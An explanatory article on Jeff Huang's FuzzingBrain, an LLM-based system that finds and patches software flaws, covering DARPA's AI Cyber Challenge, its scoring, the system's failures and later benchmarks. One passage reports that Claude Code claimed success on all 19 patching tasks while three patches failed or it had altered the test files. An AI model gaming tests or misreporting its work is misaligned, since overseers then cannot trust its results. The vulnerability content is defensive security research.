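# Jeff Huang and FuzzingBrain: finding and patching software vulnerabilities with language models in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

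## Who is Jeff Huang, and what did the AI Cyber Challenge ask his team to build?

Jeff Huang is a professor of computer science and engineering at Texas A&M University who researches ways to find errors in programs automatically. He led a team in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held from 2023 to 2025 with the health research agency ARPA-H. Each team had to build a cyber reasoning system (CRS), a program that finds and repairs security flaws in other programs without human help. Huang's team, all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain, placed fourth among seven finalists with FuzzingBrain, which uses large language models to look for flaws and write repairs.

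### Huang's earlier work

Huang earned a first degree in electrical engineering at China's National University of Defense Technology and, in 2012, a doctorate in computer science at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, according to his profile at Texas A&M Engineering. He is not the computer scientist Jeff Huang at Brown University. His early papers are about concurrent programs, in which several threads run at once and share memory. The typical error in such programs is a data race, in which two threads use the same piece of memory at the same time, at least one of them writes to it, and the result depends on which goes first. Testing often misses races because most runs happen to produce the right result.

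That interest spread through the work of O2 Lab, Huang's research group, which has published race detectors for several programming languages, fast methods of pointer analysis (working out which variables may refer to the same memory) and VRust, a tool that looks for flaws in smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. DARPA had already funded Huang before AIxCC, through a 2019 Young Faculty Award for a tool to catch type errors in scripts (Texas A&M Engineering, *Huang receives Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency Young Faculty Award*, 2019). Another of his projects that year was a "virtual expert pair programmer" to help people write correct and secure code (Texas A&M Engineering, *Huang receives early career award from Association for Computing Machinery*, 2019).

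He also appears to have co-founded Sec3, a company that audits smart contracts. Multicoin Capital, which had led Sec3's $10 million seed round, named Chris Wang and Jeff Huang as the company's founders in *Full Stack Decentralized Security* (2023) and mentioned a tenured Texas A&M professor on the team. The Block also reported the funding in *Blockchain security firm Sec3 raises $10 million in seed funding*. On its GitHub page, Sec3 gives its legal name as Coderrect Inc. and offers a data-race detector for C, C++ and Fortran, and data-race detection is also Huang's subject. His university profile lists no company, so the identification rests on Multicoin's post and the overlap in subject.

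### The team and the semifinal

Texas A&M Engineering listed five people on the team that entered the semifinal: Huang, the students Ze Sheng and Neha Manghnani, Heqing Huang of City University of Hong Kong and an expert from industry. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2024, DARPA (2024) tested nearly 40 systems on versions of five widely used programs, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx, in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together the systems found 22 of the flaws and patched 15. According to AIxCC, a team had to find flaws in more than one class of weakness to qualify. Each of the top seven teams received $2 million and a year to improve its system, on condition that it release the code as open source afterwards.

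By the final, the team spanned three universities. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu et al., 2025) lists eight authors: Sheng, Qingxiao Xu, Jianwei Huang, Matthew Woodcock, Guofei Gu and team lead Jeff Huang at Texas A&M; Heqing Huang in Hong Kong; and Alastair Donaldson at Imperial College London. The rival finalist 42-b3yond-6ug had about 15 people working full time, as its member lkmidas recalls in *Two-year Recap* (2025).

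### Fuzzing, harnesses, sanitizers and proofs

AIxCC built on fuzzing, running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for more than 1,000 open-source projects, and DARPA adopted the OSS-Fuzz format for the final.

A small invented example shows the parts. Suppose a file format stores a person's name as one byte giving the length, followed by the name itself, and the programmer has set aside 16 bytes to hold it:

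```c
void read_name(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char name[16];
    if (size < 1) return;
    size_t n = data[0];           /* length declared in the file */
    if (size - 1 < n) return;     /* file too short */
    memcpy(name, data + 1, n);    /* overflows when n > 16 */
    save(name, n);
}
```

The code never compares `n` with 16. If a file declares a length of 32 and supplies 32 bytes, `memcpy` writes the last 16 of them into memory used for something else. An attacker who chooses those bytes may be able to take control of the program.

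To call `read_name`, a fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the code under test. Here a single line, `read_name(data, size);`, would be enough. The overflow might still go unnoticed, because the program might overwrite an unimportant value and keep running. So the tester compiles the program with a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that the compiler inserts. AddressSanitizer catches this kind of error by putting forbidden zones around each buffer and stopping the program with an error report as soon as it writes into one. Other sanitizers catch the use of uninitialised memory or undefined operations such as integer overflow. Java projects in AIxCC used a fuzzer called Jazzer, which has its own checks.

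The 33 bytes that set off the error are a proof of vulnerability (POV). Sheng and colleagues formally define the task as taking a set of harnesses *H* and a piece of software *S*, and producing a harness *h* from *H*, a sanitizer *san* and an input *I* such that Trigger(*h*, *san*, *I*, *S*) is true. DARPA was slightly more lenient in the final and accepted any reproducible crash, so an input that made the program hang or run out of memory could also count.

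Ordinary fuzzing would find the bug in `read_name` almost at once. It does much worse when a program first decompresses its input or expects a well-formed document, because the program rejects nearly all randomly changed inputs early on. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran plain fuzzers on the final's known flaws for *SoK*, a study of the whole contest that Huang co-wrote. They used only harnesses that could reach a flaw and ran the fuzzers for up to six hours on each. Over three runs, the fuzzers found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Language models can help with such programs because they can work out an input format from the source code and write a script that produces valid files.

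Static analysis, the examination of code without running it, plays a supporting role. An analyzer starts at a harness and follows every function call, and every call inside those functions, to list the code that the harness can reach. That list mattered in AIxCC because a flaw that no harness could reach could not produce a scoring POV. Huang's lab had been doing similar work for years.

### What the systems had to do

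The scored final ran for about 143 hours. Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored challenges from 24 open-source projects, which ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code and contained 63 known vulnerabilities. The organisers had written most of the vulnerabilities by hand so that they would not be in any language model's training data. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. DARPA cut off the teams' access to their own cloud accounts when the round opened, so nobody could restart a crashed system.

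DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out two challenge modes. In the 16 full-scan challenges, a system received a codebase and had to find flaws anywhere in it. In the 32 delta-scan challenges, it also received a code change and could score only for flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. A flaw in old code counted if, for example, a change to a configuration setting switched on a vulnerable function that had been dormant.

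During a challenge, the organisers might also send a SARIF report, which describes a suspected vulnerability in the standard format for static-analysis tools. The system had to judge whether the report was correct. Of the 13 reports in the final, 5 were false. A system could also submit a bundle, a claim that particular POVs, patches or SARIF reports concerned the same flaw.

Patches faced the hardest tests. A patch had to apply cleanly and leave a program that still compiled. It could change only C or Java source, depending on the project, and could not touch the harness or the functional tests. The patched program then had to pass all of those tests, some of which the organisers had written themselves and which a system might have no means of running. And it had to withstand every known POV for the flaw. In the notation of Sheng and colleagues, with *S′* for the patched software:

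- for every (*h*, *san*, *I*) in POVs, Trigger(*h*, *san*, *I*, *S′*) is false;
- for every test *T* in the test suite, Pass(*T*, *S′*) is true.

The set POVs contained the proofs that all the teams had submitted, plus the organisers' own. In the `read_name` example, a poor patch might reject only files with a declared length of 32. That would stop the team's own POV, but a rival's POV with a declared length of 40 would still crash the program, so the patch would fail. Deleting both the `memcpy` and the call to `save` would stop every crash but lose every name, which the functional tests should catch. The correct patch rejects any length above 16.

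In the semifinal, a team could score for a patch only if it had found its own POV for the flaw. DARPA dropped that condition for the final, so a system could earn points for patching a flaw it had never triggered.

### The scoring formula

A team's total was the sum of its challenge scores, and for each challenge DARPA calculated

Challenge score = AM × (VDS + PRS + SAS + BDL)

where AM is an accuracy multiplier and the four terms in the bracket are the points for POVs, patches, SARIF assessments and bundles.

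| Submission | Full value |
|---|---|
| POV | 2 |
| Patch | 6 |
| SARIF assessment | 1 |
| Bundle | half the combined value of its POV and patch if it has both, plus 1 to 3 for correctly tying in a SARIF report; negative if a pairing is wrong |

The values of the first three fell with time. DARPA multiplied each by τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time), which starts at 1 and ends at 0.5. With half the time left, τ is 0.75, so a POV earns 1.5 points and a patch earns 4.5. A correct bundle of the two adds half their sum, or 3 points. A system that submitted only these three items, all correct, would score 9.

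The accuracy multiplier is AM = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of a system's submissions on that challenge that were accurate. Sheng and colleagues print it as 1 − (1 − *r*)/4, which must be a slip: under that version a system that was wrong every time would still keep three quarters of its points. The figures that Zhang and colleagues give, a loss of 6% at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%, fit the fourth power. (Sheng and colleagues also give a flat 1 point for a bundle, where DARPA's rule is the one in the table.)

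If a rival's POV breaks the patch in the worked case, the team loses the 4.5 points. Not counting the bundle, one of its two submissions is now inaccurate, so *r* is 0.5, AM is 0.9375, and the score is 0.9375 × 1.5, or about 1.4.

A good patch was worth far more than its 6 points because it could also earn points as part of a bundle. Based on totals calculated from the breakdown by Zhang and colleagues, the seven finalists earned about 42% of their points from patches, 29% from POVs, 26% from bundles and 3% from SARIF assessments. Nearly all the bundles included a patch. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned more POV points than any finalist except the winner, but it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code and finished sixth.

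Accuracy worked less directly. Its multiplier takes little off the score until a system is wrong more often than right; at 20% accuracy it removes 41%. The teams based their tactics instead on what counted as a mistake. A second POV for the same flaw didn't affect accuracy, but a second patch lowered it. lkmidas describes the trouble the rule on patches caused at 42-b3yond-6ug, which added two components shortly before the deadline to test its patches against one another and hold back the redundant ones. POVs were worth sending at once, and all seven teams did so. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that a team's POVs could also defeat its competitors' patches and so lower their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Theori, another finalist, lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions. Without that penalty, it would have finished second instead of third.

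## How did FuzzingBrain find and patch vulnerabilities, and what went wrong in the final?

FuzzingBrain relied on language models more heavily than any other finalist and used ordinary fuzzing as a fallback. Trail of Bits, which compared the seven systems based on interviews before the results came out, estimated that about 90% of FuzzingBrain's POVs came from a model reasoning directly about the code.

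### From a code change to a hundred machines

Suppose `read_name`, the invented function above, used to reject names longer than 16 bytes, and a programmer deletes the check. FuzzingBrain receives this change as a delta-scan.

A coordinating program, the CRS Web Service, builds the project and compiles each harness with each available sanitizer. The team calls each resulting executable a fuzzer. Dropbear, a program for secure remote login, has 17 harnesses, so compiling each with three sanitizers produces 51 fuzzers. The Web Service sends each fuzzer to a worker, which uses only that fuzzer to look for POVs and write patches. In the final, the workers ran on about 100 virtual machines with 32 to 192 processor cores each.

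Two other services support the workers. The Static Analysis Service looks up a function's source code, the functions a harness can reach and the call chains that lead to them. The Submission Service removes duplicates before anything goes to DARPA. According to Sheng and colleagues, it treats two POVs as duplicates if both crash at the same line. If the lines differ, it gives both crash reports to three language models and discards the second POV if at least two of them classify it as redundant.

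### Writing an input that crashes the program

The worker starts several search strategies as separate Python processes. The simplest one for delta-scans sends a model the code change, the harness's source and advice on the kinds of error the sanitizer catches, and tells it to write a Python script that creates a file called `x.bin`. For `read_name`, a good script would write the number 32 followed by 32 letters. The worker runs the script and passes the file to the harness. If the sanitizer reports an error, the worker has a POV. This stage involves no fuzzing, because the harness runs on only one file.

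A first attempt often fails. For example, the script might declare a length of 32 but supply only 20 letters, so `read_name` returns early because the file is too short. The worker then sends the model the harness's output and a coverage report, which lists the functions and branches that ran, with three lines of source on either side. The model can use this to find where the program returned early and correct the script.

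The worker gives each model up to five attempts before moving on to the next in a fixed list. It also changes models when a provider's service fails or refuses further requests. The team wrote its own software for this because the existing packages broke down under the contest's load. For the final, the team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because it believed that different models often do well on different kinds of flaw. By default, a strategy stops after 30 minutes.

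The team also tested open models, but the results did not justify a switch. In slides for DEF CON 2025, Sheng and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash located 11 of 14 flaws in a test version of Nginx, while the best open model tested, Llama 3.3 70B, located 8.

A more elaborate delta-scan strategy asks the model for five input files at a time and works through classes of weakness one by one, 10 for C and 15 for Java. It includes the full source of every changed function and uses a separate prompt for each of up to 20 call paths from the harness to the changed code. If an input doesn't crash the program, the worker leaves it in a folder of starting inputs for libFuzzer, a standard fuzzer for C, because a nearly correct file may need only a small random change to cause a crash. The worker deletes these files after 10 minutes to keep the folder small.

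In a full scan, FuzzingBrain has no code change to narrow the search. It queries the Static Analysis Service for the functions the harness can reach, which typically cuts thousands of candidates to a more manageable number, and then has models rank those functions by how likely they are to contain a flaw. The better strategies combine rankings from several models. The team still listed the size of the search among its main difficulties. On large C projects, the program that traced function calls could run for more than an hour or exhaust the memory, so the team trimmed its input and set a 10-minute limit. If the program reached that limit, the service returned an empty list.

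### Rewriting the vulnerable function

Once a worker has a POV, it starts the patching strategies. Each follows the same seven steps:

1. Choose the functions to rewrite.
2. Fetch their full source and the surrounding context.
3. Ask a model for a corrected version of each function.
4. Replace the old functions with the new ones.
5. Use Git, a version-control program, to turn the difference into a patch file.
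6. Compile the program, then run the known POVs and any functional tests.
7. If a check fails, send the errors to the model and try again.

The model writes whole functions because models made mistakes with the line numbers in patch files. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, call a set sequence like this a fixed workflow, which is easy to follow and debug but does not let the system change its plan. They warn that a search based on the crash report can miss a cause outside the functions it lists, such as a global variable.

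Sheng and colleagues consider the first step the most critical, and the strategies differ mainly in how they carry it out. One gives a model the code change, the crash report and the conversation that produced the POV, then asks which functions are vulnerable. A "greedy" strategy picks every function that the change touched, without asking the model. That would work for `read_name`, but it would fail if the change were a configuration setting that switched on a flawed function elsewhere. A third strategy uses both sets of functions.

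The remaining two strategies build on that combined list. One gives the model the paths the program took when a patch failed, and prompts it to consider functions that do not appear in the crash report. The other supplies sample patches for similar flaws and lets the model request more source code. Full scans use versions of the same strategies, but they have no code change to work from, so they depend on the crash report and the model's judgement.

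FuzzingBrain ran three to five copies of each strategy at once, so one machine could have 20 to 30 processes working on the same flaw. The Submission Service allowed at most five patches per vulnerability, but this limit still let through redundant patches, which counted as inaccurate. If FuzzingBrain submitted one correct POV and five working patches for the same flaw, only two of the six submissions would be accurate, which would cut the challenge score by about 20% before counting any bundles.

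### XPatch and its one-minute test

If half the time for a challenge passes without a POV, FuzzingBrain uses XPatch, its method for patching a flaw it has never triggered. In a delta-scan, XPatch gives the model all the functions the change touched. In a full-scan, a model first scores the reachable functions from 1 to 10, and XPatch keeps up to five that score at least 7. XPatch then tells the model to assume the flaw is in one or more of these functions and to write a patch.

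To check a patch, XPatch runs libFuzzer on the patched program for 60 seconds and accepts the patch if no new crash occurs. XPatch starts only after hours of searching have failed to crash the original program, so another minute of fuzzing would probably not cause a crash even if the patch changed nothing. The test can catch a patch that breaks the program badly, but it gives almost no evidence that the patch fixed the flaw.

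Zhang and colleagues, who read the team's submitted code, put the fuzzing time at only 25 seconds. They also found that a language model judges whether the repair is superficial, although Sheng and colleagues describe the check as fuzzing alone.

XPatch also assumes that each task contains a single flaw and submits no more than three patches. But some full-scans in the final had several flaws, including one based on the network proxy shadowsocks-libev, which had five. FuzzingBrain submitted two bundles that each paired a SARIF report with a patch without a POV, and neither was correct.

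### The practice rounds and the final

The finalists had three unscored exhibition rounds to test their systems on a separate set of challenges. FuzzingBrain produced most of its POVs and patches in these rounds within the first 30 minutes. Language models produced nearly all the POVs, and libFuzzer contributed only one or two.

In the final, FuzzingBrain found 28 vulnerabilities, including six zero-days (flaws previously unknown to the software's maintainers), and patched 14. It finished fourth with 153.7 points. Carney wrote in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that FuzzingBrain was the first finalist to find a real-world flaw in C code, and that it scored less than five minutes into a task.

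DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). Xu and colleagues give the same counts but report them as 77% and 61%, using DARPA's original total of 70, which DARPA later corrected. Six of FuzzingBrain's 28 vulnerabilities were zero-days, and the other 22 were planted flaws, about a third of the 63.

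Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. Trail of Bits received $3 million for second place and Theori $1.5 million for third. The point totals in the table come from Zhang and colleagues. They are after accuracy penalties and include a few points for SARIF assessments. The costs come from Trail of Bits (2025).

| Team | POVs | Patches | Bundles | Total | Cost per point |
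|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | $263 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 65.1 | 219.4 | $181 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 49.8 | 210.7 | $151 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 26.4 | 153.7 | $490 |

Trail of Bits also found 28 vulnerabilities and earned almost exactly as many POV points as FuzzingBrain. But it patched 19, and its lead came entirely from patches and bundles. FuzzingBrain's parallel design was also expensive. The team spent $63,200 on computing and $12,200 on language models, while Trail of Bits spent $18,500 on computing.

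The results by language suggest that FuzzingBrain's model-led search worked best in Java. It earned 29.7 points for POVs there, second only to Theori's 31.6, even though plain fuzzers do badly on Java projects. In C, where plain fuzzing works much better, FuzzingBrain earned 22.6 points, less than half the 49.1 of 42-b3yond-6ug, which built its search around fuzzing. Sheng and colleagues think they probably missed POVs by using only libFuzzer. But the Java comparison is fairer, because the organisers released nearly all the Java challenges in the first two of seven phases, while most systems were still running.

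### What failed

According to the contest's logs, FuzzingBrain did extremely well for three days but submitted nothing after day 4 of a round that lasted almost six days. The team suspects a crash or a serious bug but never found the cause. The system had stored most of its own logs on temporary cloud machines, and the logs disappeared when the provider recycled those machines after the contest.

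The stoppage must have cost points, since many of the flaws in the later phases were ones that a plain fuzzer could find. It doesn't by itself explain fourth place. Zhang and colleagues found that Trail of Bits' system stopped after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth, yet both finished ahead. (They do not list FuzzingBrain among the systems that stopped.)

The patch checks failed as well. A function call in the Python code lacked a parameter, which made the patching processes crash without reporting an error, so FuzzingBrain submitted many patches without testing them against known POVs. Only 14 of the 60 patches that counted towards its accuracy were correct, or 23%, compared with 80% of its POVs. FuzzingBrain had dozens of processes writing patches for the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues found that the bad patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, and suspect that parallel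 processes produced them without enough filtering.

In a blog post that September, Sheng and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the system had "maintained high precision through rigorous validation", but this was not true of its patches. The team lost 13.5 points to the accuracy penalty, though it would have finished fourth even without the penalty. It probably lost more from patches that a working check could have sent back for repair.

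The exhibition rounds had exposed other faults in time for the team to fix them:

- In the second round, parallel strategies all saved their inputs as `x.bin` in the same folder. One strategy could find a crash, and another could overwrite the file before the worker submitted it, so DARPA received a harmless input. The team gave each process its own file path.
- In one round, the Submission Service froze after a few hours because parts of the program were waiting for one another. In another, a service failed because someone had not updated its access keys, which the team kept in four separate files.
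- The team once used up its OpenAI credits, largely on workers whose harnesses could not reach the vulnerable code. No amount of work by a model could have produced a POV there.

To save credits, the team limited each worker's model-led search to an hour and switched off some sanitizers, including UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer on every project. That was the sanitizer that could reveal a planted integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d, so FuzzingBrain missed the bug. Trail of Bits was the only finalist to find it.

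Many of these are ordinary software bugs, and they were harder to find because AI wrote more than 90% of the program's code. The program had about 50,000 lines of Go and 50,000 of Python. Sheng and colleagues say using AI sped up development but left them debugging code they did not know well.

### The open-source release

DARPA scheduled the release of FuzzingBrain's code for 10 August 2025, two days after it announced the results. The team published its semifinal system and the full system it ran in the final, including all 23 search and patching strategies. It also released a version that runs on a single machine, which is useful because few software maintainers could afford to rent a hundred machines. The FuzzingBrain website offers this version as a Docker image (a package with the program and everything it needs to run), and the user supplies the address of the code repository to examine.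 The team also used 36 challenges from the exhibition rounds to create a public leaderboard for comparing language models.

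## Have better models or better system design improved the results since?

Better models and better system design have both helped, but the gain from models is easier to demonstrate because researchers can change the model and keep the rest of the system the same. The effect of design is harder to isolate. The team's second system, FuzzingBrain V2, found far more of the flaws in the final's C code than the first did, but it also had newer models and more information to start with.

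### Changing only the model

For its public leaderboard, the team runs FuzzingBrain with a single model on each of 36 challenges, 16 in C and 20 in Java. Sheng and colleagues allow one hour per challenge and award AIxCC's full points for each POV and patch. They do the static analysis in advance and tell the system which fuzzer can trigger the flaw, so one machine is enough. The team announced on the FuzzingBrain website that it planned monthly runs with the latest models, but the announcement gives no scores.

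The slides that Huang, Sheng and colleagues presented at DEF CON in August 2025 do give scores, for 19 delta-scan challenges from nine projects:

| Model | POVs | Patches | Average time (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 19 | 22:03 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 18 | 19 | 32:58 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18 | 19 | 25:17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 | 19 | 18:29 |
| o3-pro | 18 | 16 | 39:58 |
| o4-mini | 18 | 15 | 19:51 |
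| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 15 | 11 | 28:12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 7 | 20:43 |

FuzzingBrain patched 7 of the 19 flaws with GPT-4o, one of the five models the team used in the final, and all 19 with Claude Sonnet 4. But six of the eight models produced 18 POVs each, so the challenges were too easy to separate the better models. The patches also probably faced a weaker test than in the final, where patches had to withstand other teams' POVs.

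The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) later ran an outside test on harder material, reported in *CRSBench Results*. It gave identical prompts to five coding agents, which are programs that let a model read files, edit them and run commands. The agents had three attempts to find and fix each of 51 flaws from the AIxCC final. Two of the five entries used Anthropic's Claude Code with different models. It found 47 flaws and fixed 42 with Claude Opus 4.6, but found only 23 and fixed 16 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus cost ten times as much to run, at $10.91 per search against $1.09 for Haiku.

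Open models had improved too. Huang's team had decided in 2025 that switching to them was not justified, but in OpenSSF's test the open model GLM-5.1, running in a different agent, found 43 flaws at $2.11 per search. The five entries in the test differed much more in finding flaws than in fixing them, and each fixed between 70% and 94% of the flaws it found.

### Four ways to organise a patching system

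Xu and colleagues varied the design instead. They took 19 Java flaws from AIxCC's delta-scans and gave each system the source code, the code change, a working POV and the functional tests, so that it only had to write the repair. They compared four designs:

- **Fixed workflow.** This is the set sequence of steps that FuzzingBrain used in the final.
- **Single agent.** One model chooses each action from a set of specialised tools, for example to look up a function, apply a change, undo it or run the tests. A failed patch becomes one more piece of evidence for its next choice.
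- **Multi-agent system.** Separate agents collect code, diagnose the cause, plan the repair, write it and test it, and they share a common record. If a patch fails, a "reflection" agent examines the failure and sends the work back to whichever stage needs to change.
- **General coding agent.** Claude Code has no special patching tools. It uses the command line, writes its own search scripts and keeps a to-do list.

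| Design | Fixed with GPT-5 | Fixed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow (FuzzingBrain) | 12 | 10 |
| Single agent | 12 | 13 |
| Multi-agent system | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Code | not tested | 16 |

Claude Code repaired three more flaws than the best specialised system, a small lead in a sample of 19. Xu and colleagues conclude that architecture and the number of rounds of revision matter more than the model's ability alone. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because in their own results the multi-agent system repaired five fewer flaws when they changed its model. It is safer to conclude that elaborate specialised designs did not reliably beat simple ones.

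On flaws that at least two systems could fix, Claude Code used between 103,000 and 367,000 tokens (the short chunks of text that models process) per repair, while FuzzingBrain's workflow with GPT-5 never used more than about 30,000. Claude Code also reported success on all 19 flaws, but when the researchers ran the full tests themselves, they found three cases in which the patched program failed or the agent had altered the test files.

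One of Claude Code's failures was in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. A loop meant to count the colons in a network address started each search from the beginning of the text, so it kept finding the same colon and never ended. The correct repair starts each search one character after the last colon it found. Claude Code stopped before testing its patch against every POV. The multi-agent system with GPT-5 fixed the flaw after 60 agent calls and about 586,000 tokens, while FuzzingBrain's old workflow, with the same model, needed fewer than 3,000 tokens.

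### How FuzzingBrain V2 searches

*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds vulnerabilities but does not patch them. The paper leaves patching, where the first system lost many points, to future work.

V2 is built around the Suspicious Point, a short report on one possible flaw. For the invented `read_name` function, it might state that after the check on the file's length, `memcpy` copies `n` bytes into a 16-byte buffer without comparing `n` with 16. The report also records the function's name, the type of flaw and a confidence score. It locates the flaw by describing the surrounding logic, because models often make up line numbers. Sheng and colleagues chose this unit as a compromise between a whole function and a single line. A model that judges a whole function tends to focus on one pattern and overlook others, and a single line gives it too little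 context.

Each worker still handles one harness and one sanitizer. In a full scan, it goes through four stages:

1. A model reads the harness and divides the code it can reach into at most five features, such as the part of an image library that reads a file's header. V2 searches by feature because developers write harnesses to test features.
2. A generator agent examines one function at a time and reports anything doubtful as a Suspicious Point.
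3. A verifier agent traces whether an input could reach that point and whether the existing checks work. It rejects a report only when it is certain, because a failed attempt at a POV costs little and a rejected flaw may be lost for good.
4. A third agent tries to write a POV, which the team's later papers call a proof of concept (PoC). It writes Python scripts that each produce three different inputs, and it has up to 40 attempts. After 15, it can also trace which functions an input reached.

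Two layers of fuzzing run alongside the agents. The Global Fuzzer explores broadly throughout the task, using starting inputs that a model writes for each feature and for each rejected Suspicious Point. The SP Fuzzer concentrates on one Suspicious Point, testing the inputs that the third agent writes and randomly changing the failed ones while the model prepares its next attempt.

Tracing helped the agent trigger a flaw in how a program handled leap seconds. The program looked up the seconds of a timestamp in a table of 60 entries, numbered 0 to 59. A leap second is numbered 60, so looking it up made the program read past the end of the table. But an earlier check let through only certain historical leap seconds. After about 40 rounds, the agent saw from the trace that its inputs were never reaching the vulnerable function. It then tried one historical date after another and triggered the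 flaw after 127 rounds.

### How much V2's score shows

FuzzingBrain V2 found 36 of the 40 C and C++ flaws in the AIxCC final. The winner, Team Atlanta, had found 29, and the first FuzzingBrain had found 14. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 found 26 when Sheng and colleagues ran it for up to two hours per flaw with a person guiding it.

The contest scores are a poor baseline for judging V2. The finalists had to work out which harness and sanitizer could expose each flaw, while the researchers gave V2 the right pair every time. For a program like Dropbear, that would mean searching with one fuzzer instead of 51. V2 also ran on Claude 4.5 models, which did not exist during the contest. The first FuzzingBrain stopped submitting after day 4, so its total of 14 partly reflects a breakdown. The comparison leaves out Java, where the first FuzzingBrain had done best.

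The comparison with Claude Code is fairer because both systems knew the right harness and sanitizer and used models of the same generation. V2 found ten more flaws, which is good evidence for its design, even though it had up to four hours on full scans. That lead may not have lasted, since Claude Code with the next version of Opus found 92% of the 51 flaws in OpenSSF's test with only basic instructions. This is about the same share as V2 found, but the test used a different selection of flaws and gave Claude Code three attempts of up to eight hours.

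It is less likely that the models had memorised the answers. Xu and colleagues note that Sonnet 4.5, which writes V2's inputs, came out before the contest's data became public. They do not say this of Opus 4.5, a later release that V2 uses to divide the code into features. But the researchers could study the flaws while they built V2, and they do not report holding any back for the final test.

Sheng and colleagues spent $1,785.60 on models for the 40 flaws, more than half of it on the four that V2 never found. They report that a successful delta-scan took an average of $19.40 and 12 minutes, but their figures for the individual flaws average about $23 and 14 minutes. V2 found six Wireshark flaws in under half a minute each, while one flaw in curl took 100 minutes and cost $130.

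These costs also depend on knowing the right fuzzer. The researchers capped each delta-scan at $150, so trying all 51 of Dropbear's fuzzers could cost up to $7,650. Other contest systems also need a spending limit. *OSS-CRS* (2026), which describes a framework for reusing them, reports that a single run without budget controls can cost more than $1,000 an hour.

The best evidence about V2's design comes from the team's experiments in removing one part at a time:

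| Version | Flaws found | Average minutes, delta-scan | Average minutes, full-scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete V2 | 36 | 12 | 18 |
| Without Global Fuzzer | 35 | 24 | 31 |
| Without verifier | 30 | 38 | mostly ran out of time |
| Without division into features | 29 | 12 | 48 |
| Without dynamic analysis | 28 | 25 | 27 |
| Without SP Fuzzer | 19 | 2 | 2 |

Without its dynamic analysis tools, which show what happened when an input ran, V2 found only one of the 12 flaws the researchers had classed as hard, compared with nine for the complete system. The first FuzzingBrain had also used coverage reports, so the result supports an idea the team already had.

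The drop to 19 doesn't measure how much the random changes add by themselves. The SP Fuzzer also tests the inputs the model writes, so removing it disables most of the model's work as well as the targeted fuzzing.

The verifier mainly saves time. It passed only 96 of the generator's 1,277 Suspicious Points. It wrongly rejected a report of one real flaw, but V2 still found the flaw by fuzzing from inputs based on that report.

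V2 is designed for cases where one input causes one crash, so it cannot represent an attack in which one request corrupts the program and a second one crashes it. It can also stop at a shallow bug before reaching a deeper one. The version without a verifier found one flaw that the complete system missed, probably because it got past a bug that was blocking access to that flaw.

### Harder tests for newer models

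V2 scores 36 out of 40 on the contest's C flaws, which leaves little room to measure further progress. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) presents 77 new challenges drawn from published bug reports in 43 projects. A model gets the source code and a harness, and has 100 turns and 30 minutes to cause as many different crashes as it can. It can test inputs one by one, but it cannot use the internet or run a fuzzer on the program used for grading.

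Earlier benchmarks usually gave credit only for one known flaw. CyberGym, for example, requires an input that crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired one, so a model that finds a different flaw may get no credit. The team had planned to count only the known flaw too, until its experiments showed that models often found others. It now counts any crash outside the harness that happens the same way three times in a row.

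To tell crashes apart, the benchmark compares the type of error and the names of up to three functions involved. This is a rough method. If two parts of a program called `read_name`, its one missing check could count as two crashes. The score for each challenge is therefore

Challenge score = min(3, *s*) × *D*

where *s* is the number of distinct crashes and *D* is a difficulty weight from 1 to 5.

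| Model | Challenges with a crash (of 77) | Score (of 579) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60 | 196 | $193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 156 | $253 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 58 | $43 |

The number of challenges with a crash is more informative than the score, because the team based the score's weights on how these same three models performed, as it acknowledges. A challenge has a weight of 1 if all three models crashed it and 5 if none did. The 13 challenges that no model crashed are worth 195 points, a third of the total. None of the three could have earned those points, because a crash by any of them would have lowered the challenge's weight.

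Even the 60 is not comparable with V2's 36 out of 40, because Opus 4.8 may have caused a crash in many of those challenges without finding the flaw in the original report. But Opus also often stopped early. It used a median of 51 turns despite instructions to search thoroughly, and Sonnet outscored it on the easier challenges. A system that made Opus continue might do better with the same model. The team tested only Anthropic's models and plans to expand the benchmark to 1,000 challenges.

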